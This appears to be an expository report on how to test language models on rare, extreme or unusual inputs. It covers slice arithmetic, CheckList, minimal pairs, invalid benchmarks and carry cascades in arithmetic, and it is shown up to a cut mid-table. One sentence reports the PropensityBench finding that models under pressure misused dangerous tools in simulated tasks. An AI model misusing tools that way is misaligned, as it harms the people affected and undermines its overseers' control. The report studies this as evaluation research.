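# Testing language models on rare and extreme inputs

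## What held-out accuracy measures and what it misses

A language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. Developers have long judged such models by held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A model can score almost perfectly on this measure and still fail on inputs that are rare in its training data, or that are longer, larger or stranger than anything there.

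Behavioural tests evaluate a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. A targeted test is a behavioural test with inputs built to exercise one specific ability or suspected weakness. Knowing how the models work and what a held-out score guarantees helps explain why such tests are needed.

### How a Transformer predicts text

Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than a programmer.

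The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the base version of the 2017 model). Attention, the model's core operation, ignores word order on its own, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves, partly because they thought the waves might let a model handle sequences longer than any in training, an ability now called length generalization.

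The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three new vectors from each incoming one: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at all the positions it may draw on, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form:

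Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here softmax turns scores into weights, and dₖ is the length of the key vectors. When the model generates text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so each prediction depends only on what came before. A small conventional network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, is the main reason one prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token.

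The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Post-training then adapts the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a language model, the pre-training objective is an average over the training text, so a pattern that appears in one document out of a million has little effect on the weights.

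### What a held-out test guarantees

To make a held-out test, a researcher shuffles a dataset and sets part of it aside before training. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), this was for decades almost the only condition researchers placed on how training and test data relate. Scores on such tests rose fast. On GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to more than 90 within a year.

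When a dataset is split at random, the test set is a fair sample from the training distribution, the process that generated the training data. Accuracy on the test set therefore estimates the model's average accuracy over that distribution, and a larger test set gives a tighter estimate. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. The contract does not cover any particular input, any small group of inputs or any other distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an in-distribution test, and a good score on it does not show how well the system would translate a text message.

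Models with similar held-out accuracy can perform very differently on other kinds of input. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Transformer, on the same dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples kept out of training, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. In one such pair, the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

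D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying condition underspecification. Many different models fit the training distribution equally well, the held-out score cannot distinguish them, and which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They also found underspecification in medical imaging, computer vision and predictions from health records. The result makes it hard to attribute a weakness to either the Transformer or its training data, since all 100 copies of BERT shared both.

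Even this limited guarantee is weaker for the large models that companies release. Outsiders can rarely draw a random sample of the training data, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions. The average score applies to the mixture of questions the benchmark's makers chose, and some of those questions may have leaked into training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) warned that held-out accuracy often overestimates performance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap" between results before release and results in real use.

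### How a failing slice disappears into the average

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a stated property. If a tester divides all inputs into slices that do not overlap, the overall error is a sum:

E = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ

where f is the frequency of a slice and e is the error rate within it. The frequencies belong to a reference distribution, the stated distribution of inputs relative to which someone defines a failure rate. In a held-out test, that is the training distribution.

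A hypothetical model reads the total from scanned invoices. A few of the documents are credit notes, which have negative totals because the seller owes the buyer money. The model always drops the minus sign.

| Slice | Frequency | Error rate in slice | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 97.0% | 1% | 0.970 points |
| Invoices with handwritten corrections | 2.9% | 5% | 0.145 points |
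| Credit notes | 0.1% | 100% | 0.100 points |
| All documents | 100% | | 1.215 points |

The model's accuracy is about 98.8%. If its developers fixed all its errors on credit notes, accuracy would rise to about 98.9%. A test set of 10,000 documents would contain around ten credit notes, and the gain would be no larger than the sampling error of the accuracy estimate (about 0.11 points). Lowering the error rate on ordinary invoices from 1% to 0.8% would raise accuracy almost twice as much, so a team trying to improve overall accuracy has reason to work on ordinary invoices instead of credit notes.

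Suppose a wholesaler buys the system, and a fifth of the wholesaler's documents are credit notes. The overall error rate is now about 21%, even though the model and its error rate within each slice haven't changed. The overall rate also counts every mistake equally, whether the model misread an amount by one cent or recorded a refund as a debt.

In the invented case, somebody already knew that credit notes were worth counting separately, but often nobody knows which subsets matter. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for unrecognised subsets in medical image data and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones. The features that marked the poorly performing subsets included low prevalence, poor labels and subtle visual signs. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple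 and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, treat the problem mathematically, looking for a single predictor that does about as well on every group as the best predictor for that group alone. This is much stricter than requiring a good average.

Even slices of 0.1% matter, because language contains a great many of them. Speakers keep producing sentences that nobody has produced before, so individually improbable sentences together make up a large share of all text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how well models estimate the probabilities of such sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a Transformer on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute every sentence's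 true probability. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output and compared the models' estimates with the true values on 500,000 other sentences. The models assigned these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't remove it. Perplexity, the usual average score for predicting held-out text, may not reveal an error concentrated in rare sentences.

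### Rare, extreme and new in kind

A rare input is one that the training distribution can produce but seldom does. Few randomly chosen sums, for example, contain a carry cascade, in which a carry passes through several neighbouring columns because the digits in each sum to 9. Such inputs make up a similarly tiny share of a random held-out set, though a large enough set would contain many of them.

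An extreme input lies beyond the range of the training data on some measurable scale, such as length, number of digits or number of steps. If a model's training data only includes sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, a sum of two 40-digit numbers is extreme, and a random held-out set of any size will contain no such sums. The rules of addition stay the same, so the sum still has a correct answer. Hupkes and colleagues class such cases as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct output does not.

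Some inputs differ from the training data in kind rather than degree. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tests such inputs on a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain essentially no typos. The experimenters fed the model text one character at a time, so that a misspelling could not change how the text split into tokens, and put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words.

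"Out-of-distribution" is the broader term and covers any input drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A test set made up entirely of carry cascades is out-of-distribution even though each sum in it could have appeared in training. The label is hard to justify for a large model because pre-training data for leading models covers much of the public web, which is why the TinyStories researchers used a toy model. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used product reviews and medical diagnosis cases collected after 2021 as new material, but acknowledges that both kinds of text are so common online that they may not have been out-of-distribution. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) points out, nobody can settle the question while the training data is unavailable. Hupkes and colleagues classify such studies as "assumed shift" and include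 several tasks from the large BIG-bench benchmark in that category.

Disclosure has not solved the problem. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, reported a mean of 41, down 17 points in a year. Stricter indicators may explain part of the fall, but training data was a weak spot in earlier editions too. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims only at a "common minimal baseline". AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported 20 missing summaries, and its researchers found some of the published ones only by accident. Even a complete summary would not let a tester check whether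 a particular sentence was in the data.

For released models, describing a test input by something measurable, such as its length or estimated frequency, is safer than calling it out-of-distribution. Researchers who train their own small models can use that term because they can control the training data.

### Capability, reliability and conduct

People who test a model on unusual inputs may want to know whether it can do a task at all, how reliably it does the task, or what it does in unusual situations. A result on one of these questions is easily mistaken for a result on another.

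A capability is something a model can do under good conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because it might have succeeded with a clearer prompt or room to reason step by step. A single success is stronger evidence that the model has the capability, if the answer was not in its training data.

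Reliability is how dependably a model does what it can do. Suppose two agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always completes eight of them and never completes the other two, while agent B completes each of the ten with probability 0.8. Both have a mean success rate of 80%. But over five runs A completes the same eight tasks every time, while B has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing any given task in all five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by taking the success rate p on each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. In the long run A scores 1 and B scores 0.36. Because A's two certain failures count as perfectly consistent, the score is only meaningful alongside accuracy. One run per task is enough to find the tasks A fails, but finding all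 the tasks B can fail takes repeated runs.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. Results varied from run to run even though they set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, with moderate gains on a set of customer-service tasks and almost none on open-ended assistant tasks. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still disrupted many models' performance. Two benchmarks, each with a single software set-up around the model, are a narrow base for a claim about the whole industry, but the finding fits the slice arithmetic, in which a rising average does not limit how failures are distributed.

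Conduct concerns what a model tends to do when several courses of action are open to it. Psychologists model ability with a curve that only rises:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies, which they call propensities, need a curve shaped like a hill:

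P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ mark the ends of the range in which it helps, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, but an overcautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500. The arithmetic is easy, and the error comes from being too willing or too unwilling to take risks. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

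A model's accuracy on ordinary tasks can be unrelated to how safely it behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025) put models under pressure in simulated tasks where they had access to dangerous tools, and found that general capability was largely unrelated to the propensity to misuse those tools. Testers who want to know how a model behaves in an unusual situation therefore have to simulate that situation and observe the model.

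The report first covers experiments on small models trained from scratch, theory about what Transformers can compute, and tests of released models on unusual lengths, sizes and tasks. It then covers statistical estimates of rare failure rates, staged high-stakes scenarios and records of real use.

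## How a targeted test is designed

A targeted test starts with a guess about where a model will fail. Consider a sentiment classifier, a program that labels a review as positive, negative or neutral. It may have learned short phrases such as "not bad" without learning how negation works in general. That would be enough for most reviews, but not for "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A tester can turn this suspicion into a test in six steps:

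1. Name the ability. Here it is handling negation.
2. State where it should break, precisely enough that the results could prove the guess wrong. If the model only knows short phrases, it should cope when the negation stands next to the word it reverses and fail when the two are further apart.
3. Build inputs that isolate the ability. Short sentences with ordinary words leave little else to go wrong.
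4. Fix the correct answers before running the model.
5. Add controls, such as similar sentences without a negation. If the model fails on those too, negation isn't the problem.
6. Score each kind of sentence as a separate slice.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three commercial classifiers and on two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates:

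| Kind of sentence | Example | Google | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | "I despised that aircraft" | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Negation next to the word | "The food is not poor" | 54.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 90.4% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Neutral words in between | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

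BERT made no errors on the plain sentences, so its problem was negation, not vocabulary. It also did far worse when the negation was distant, as predicted.

A held-out test would have missed this, even with a separate slice for negation. The two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on film reviews and scored 91.5% and 93.9% on held-out reviews that contained a negation. Real reviews probably also contain other words that indicate the right answer, so a model could score well without handling the negation correctly.

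### CheckList

The negation tests are part of CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues adapted from software engineering in 2020. The tester fills in a grid with three types of test as columns and abilities as rows, such as vocabulary, negation, recognising names and following the order of events.

A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers, like the negation sentences above. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada", the prediction of Google's classifier changed for 20.8% of them. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more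 positive, but Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance and directional tests only compare two outputs of the same model, so a tester can run them on real text without knowing the correct labels. They also work on much harder tasks. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment that added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, for models that reason by default and for those that don't. If anything, the models rated the altered problems as slightly easier.

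Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find bugs. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial classifiers already had its own tests, including some for negation. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

In the second study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group got no help and another got CheckList's list of abilities. A third group got the list plus templates, which are sentence patterns with slots that software fills from word lists.

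| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list alone, which suggests that people mainly needed help deciding what to test. Each group had only six people, so the gap between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, though a new rater gave nearly the same totals.

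### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one small respect, so that any difference in the model's behaviour must come from that respect. Often the tester doesn't ask the model to write anything. The tester takes two finished sentences and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them, adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

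The model passes if "The cats sleep" gets a higher score than "The cats sleeps".

The objection to this method is that people use language models to write text, and a model might never write anything close to either sentence. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by using minimal pairs to check claims they had good reason to think were false. One claim was that English–German translation systems constantly replace nouns with "Ding", the German for "thing". They put "Ding" into human translations and compared the scores that systems gave the original and altered versions. A small system trained to imitate a larger one scored the altered version higher 5.3% of the time, although actual machine translations almost never contain this error. With pairs built from machine translations instead of human ones, the figure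 fell to 1.3%.

They also tested a mistake that translation systems do make, dropping the prefix "un-" and so reversing a word's meaning. With the machine-written pairs, the rate fell from 21.7% to 6.1%. These pairs removed most of the false alarm about "Ding" but still showed the real problem.

Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend machine-written text for predicting what a model will normally produce. They still see a use for human-written or deliberately strange pairs, which show how well a model handles improbable text. Tests of rare inputs are usually meant to measure this, but a tester can't use a model's preference between two odd sentences to predict what it would write.

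### Generated test cases

For puzzles and arithmetic, a tester can write a program that produces as many inputs as needed, with a setting for difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding one disk roughly doubles the length. A second program can check every move. A generator for flip-flop tasks, which test whether a model remembers a single bit, instead controls how many irrelevant instructions come between storing the bit and reading it.

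Newly generated problems are also unlikely to be in the training data, which makes collections such as *BeyondBench* (2025) useful. *BeyondBench* has easy, medium and hard versions of each task. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy against complexity instead of reporting one number. In its experiments, most models were reliable at the two lowest complexity levels, erratic at the next two and much worse from the fifth level on. A single average over those levels would depend mostly on how many hard levels the tester had included.

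Ordinary language is harder to generate by rule, so testers now often have a language model write the cases. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used this approach to look for weaknesses that nobody had guessed in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. A general language model, LLaMA2 7B, writes 100,000 sentences, each starting from a few words of existing text.
2. The same model and the classifier under test both label every sentence. Software keeps the 10,000 sentences on which their probabilities differ most.
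3. People read through these sentences for patterns, turn each pattern into a template with a known answer, and test the classifier on the filled-in templates.

One sentiment classifier scored 92.4% on a standard benchmark. On sentence pairs built like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." it scored 10.17%, and it scored 0.56% when the two sentences were in the opposite order.

The second step only finds disagreements between the two models, so it misses any mistake they both make. The general model was hardly more accurate than the classifier (93.0% on the same benchmark), so there may be many such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that irony often misled the classifiers, but they couldn't turn it into a template.

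*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing test questions instead. GPT-4o rewrites each question with one small change, such as a typo, a passive verb, a negation or a switch to Singaporean English. Software discards rewrites that change too much of the text. For the classification tasks, human annotators then reject rewrites that are unnatural or lack the intended change, and work out the correct answer again without seeing the old one. They can choose "not sure", which removes questions that the rewrite made ambiguous.

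The score counts how often a change in wording flips a model between right and wrong:

U = (100 / N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

N is the number of questions. oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original version of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is defined the same way for the modified version. A switch from wrong to right also counts, because it shows that the answer depended on the wording.

On school mathematics problems, typos barely affected the 2025 models. Adding a negation affected them much more, with a U of 7 for GPT-5 and 18 for Llama 3.1. On a test of following instructions, negation produced a U between 22 and 24 for all five models. Across the six tasks, natural rewordings generally affected the models more than typos did.

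U is hard to interpret without a control, because answers can change from one run to the next even when the wording doesn't. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on every run, two runs on identical text would give a U of about 18. Running the original questions twice would show how much of the score comes from this variation. Each test also has only about 100 cases, which is enough to reveal common failures but not rare ones.

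GPT-4o both wrote the changes and took the test, so Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether it did better on the kinds of change it was good at writing. They found no clear relation. For example, GPT-4o was good at producing Singaporean English, but its answers were often unstable when a question used that dialect.

### Tests that stop being informative

A hard test can become easy as models improve. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) examined the robustness tests then in use. They went through 177 papers to find common pairings of training and test data, and evaluated more than 20 models with up to 13 billion weights on them.

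In 14 of the pairings with out-of-domain test data (text from a different source than the training data), at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on the new source. These test sets are still literally out-of-distribution, but they are no longer much use for measuring how robust a good model is. Other out-of-domain sets remained difficult, including nearly all of those for checking claims and recognising paraphrases.

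Every model scored above 89% on the standard test for spotting duplicate questions, but accuracy on the CheckList cases went as low as 51%. Larger models did better, though the improvement levelled off well short of a perfect score.

Contrast sets extend the idea of minimal pairs. Each set contains several nearly identical questions, often with different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. Flan-T5-11B, which had been trained on nearly all of the tasks, did much worse by this measure than on the original questions alone. Writing out a chain of thought first didn't help it on any of the datasets.

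The weakest method was the automated adversarial attack, in which software keeps editing an input until the model's answer changes. Researchers usually count every changed answer as a success, but sometimes the edit changes the input's meaning and the new answer is right. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the five attack methods changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases. Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same and a simple detector didn't flag the edit. Under this definition, the success rate of one attack, TextFooler, against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. This drop is extreme because the detector was trained on TextFooler's edits. But the success rate of DeepWordBug, an attack not used in the detector's training, also fell by about 50 percentage points on that task.

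Training on the test cases can also make a test uninformative. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, studied this with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts that tests hate-speech detectors on 29 behaviours in 11 classes. One behaviour in the negation class is recognising that "No [group] deserves to die" isn't hateful. They trained BERT models on part of the set, holding out either a single behaviour, all cases about one target group, or a whole class of behaviours.

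The models got better at behaviours and target groups they hadn't trained on, but not at whole classes they hadn't trained on, and their scores on ordinary tweets fell. One harmless tweet, written with a space between all the letters, asked for a scholarship. A model gave the correct label a probability of 98.46% before the extra training and 1.39% afterwards. In HateCheck, text spaced out like this is always hateful, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

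A developer can use test cases to fix a model, but then needs other evidence that the fix worked. Luz de Araujo and Roth's results suggest leaving whole classes of behaviour out of the fix and testing the model on those, as well as on ordinary data.

### Showing that an input is unfamiliar

A model may fail on an input because its training data contained little like it, or because the input is difficult in itself. A tester needs evidence about what the training data contained before attributing the failure to unfamiliarity.

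The best evidence that an input is rare is a known training distribution, like the typo-free TinyStories in *At the Edge of Understanding*. The drawback is that the model is very small, with 25 million weights in this case.

For released models, testers can use public signs that material is rare in the training data. One sign is that few people produce it, so *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses esoteric programming languages such as Brainfuck. Another is its date. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared results on puzzles from before and after the end of the models' training data, and found that weaker models lost more accuracy on the newer ones. Neither sign is conclusive, because a developer can generate training data in a scarce language and a new puzzle may closely resemble an old one.

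A third approach looks for signs of unfamiliarity inside the model, which goes beyond behavioural testing. *At the Edge of Understanding* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks down the vectors inside a Transformer. It converts each vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

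ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the constants in W, b and D. Each position in z is called a feature, and ideally it stands for a recognisable concept. If an input is unlike the data that the autoencoder trained on, the rebuilt vector x̂ should be less accurate, or unusual features should become active. The study combines both signs in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

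Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Features that are rarely active therefore add the most to the score.

In the small model, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so it may be hard to tell from the score of one short passage whether it contains typos.

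The score did help in choosing training data. When the researchers trained the model further on text with typos, high-scoring passages improved the model more than the same number of low-scoring ones.

Typos also lowered the accuracy of larger models. With typos in 5% of the words on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Typos also activated extra features in Llama. But Llama's autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, not on Llama's training data, so the extra features may partly reflect differences between the test text and chats.

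The energy score may not measure unfamiliarity in general. On the same passages, it had almost no correlation with two established measures, entropy and Mahalanobis distance (below 0.09 for both), so the three can't all be measuring the same thing. It also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.

### What makes a test invalid

Many apparent failures of a model are faults in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 such cases from six physics benchmarks. The model was wrong in only 19. The question or the official answer was defective in 194, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though the second figure leaves out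 86 of the original 202 questions.

Wrong answer keys are a particular danger for targeted tests, because testers look for items that models fail, and models "fail" items with a wrong key. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that image classifiers get wrong, about 40% of the labels checked by hand were wrong, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). Statistics can help find such items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) takes the results of many models, fits the kind of ability curve that psychologists use, and flags suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others.

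Some test items have no solution. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers reported that models' accuracy collapsed when puzzles grew beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, several pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat with three seats, under rules about who could be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that this is impossible with more than five pairs, yet the test counted models' answers to those versions as failures. Apple's researchers responded by restricting their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and added that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

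*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat with three seats. The number of pairs was supposed to set the difficulty, but it was a poor measure of it.

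A failure caused by an output limit can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. The Apple study included the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves to solve with 15 disks. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a full solution would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. In a small number of trials, Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, and several models got it right. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves itself.

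Length limits and models' tendency to cut long answers short explain only part of the collapse, and real errors explain the rest. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro began to struggle at around eight disks even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time.

Limits on answer length or time also affect other tests of reasoning models. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, one model reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens in 13% of its answers. *Puzzling-Bench* stops each answer after 600 seconds. Models run out of time mostly on the puzzles they find hardest. Leaving those cases out makes a slow model look better than it is, but counting them as wrong fails to distinguish slowness from inability. A tester can at least report how often each model hit the limit.

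Prompt format and grading cause similar confusion. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, and its grading software originally accepted only exact wording for some answers. When its developers turned nine of those questions into multiple choice, apparent reasoning failures on them fell from 107 to 16, although the list of options may also have made the questions easier. In one case in *Auditing the Audit* (2026), the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Changing the prompt format then changed how many answers the software could read, which looked like a change in the model's ability. Reading a sample of the failures by hand would catch most such problems.

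Finally, a test may have no human baseline. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 questions that its developers meant to be trivially easy for people, but they didn't run a controlled study to confirm this. All eight models failed three of the questions in every run. Without human results, it is hard to tell whether the models share a weakness or the questions are flawed.

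## Adding numbers: a rare case that near-perfect models get wrong

Researchers can study a rare slice closely in integer addition, because they can calculate exactly how often each kind of question occurs and have trained small Transformers only on arithmetic. Carry cascades are the rare slice that these models get wrong.

### Why the first digit can depend on the last

People usually add from right to left. For 555 + 446, the steps are:

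| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 6 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1001. The digits in the tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so neither column produces a carry by itself, but each passes on the carry from the column to its right.

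A language model normally writes numbers from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit of the answer before the others. In this case, the first digit depends on the units digits. For example, 555 + 444 is 999 and 555 + 445 is 1000, so raising the last digit by one changes every digit of the answer.

A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does. If the digits sum to 9, the column sends a carry only if it receives one from the right. Only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so a model that takes only the next column or two into account will be right most of the time.

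### A model that checks two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a single-layer Transformer to add two five-digit numbers. They used 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions for training, far too few for the model to succeed by memorising answers. A follow-up by Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, revised in 2026, reports that the model's accuracy was 99%.

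To find out how the model added, Quirke and Barez went beyond behavioural testing. They recorded which digits each part of the model drew on, and switched parts off to see which answers changed. The layer has three heads, which are attention operations that run side by side. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the heads split the work like this:

1. One head adds the two digits in the same column and keeps only the last digit of the result.
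2. Another head classifies the next column to the right as producing a carry, summing to exactly 9, or neither.
3. The remaining head checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

A small network then combines the three results. Quirke and Barez suggest that this network has memorised the right digit for each of the 60 possible combinations (10 × 3 × 2), but they didn't test this. They also didn't work out how the model computes the first two digits of the answer, which it learned faster than the middle ones.

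The procedure can handle 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry passes through two such columns, and the column where it starts is outside the procedure's range. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would do badly on sums like this, and they confirmed this in experiments.

They also published the procedure as pseudo-code. For 555 + 446, it gives 0001 instead of 1001, because the carry never reaches the leading digit. The follow-up gives a different wrong answer, 0901, which is the result if each digit depends on only one column to its right.

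The error rates fit the two-column version better. A random five-digit sum defeats it when a column that sums to 10 or more has two columns that sum to 9 directly to its left. Such a run can start in three places, so its probability is:

3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%

A model that checked only one column would get about 17% of random sums wrong. When Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer model again for the follow-up, it made 12,621 errors in a million questions, or 1.26%. If those questions were a random sample, the model failed on most cascades and very little else.

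### How often a random test would include a cascade

Longer numbers leave more room for cascades, but deep ones remain rare. These are the frequencies for random ten-digit sums:

| Columns summing to 9 that the carry passes through | Share of sums | Expected number in a test of 10,000 |
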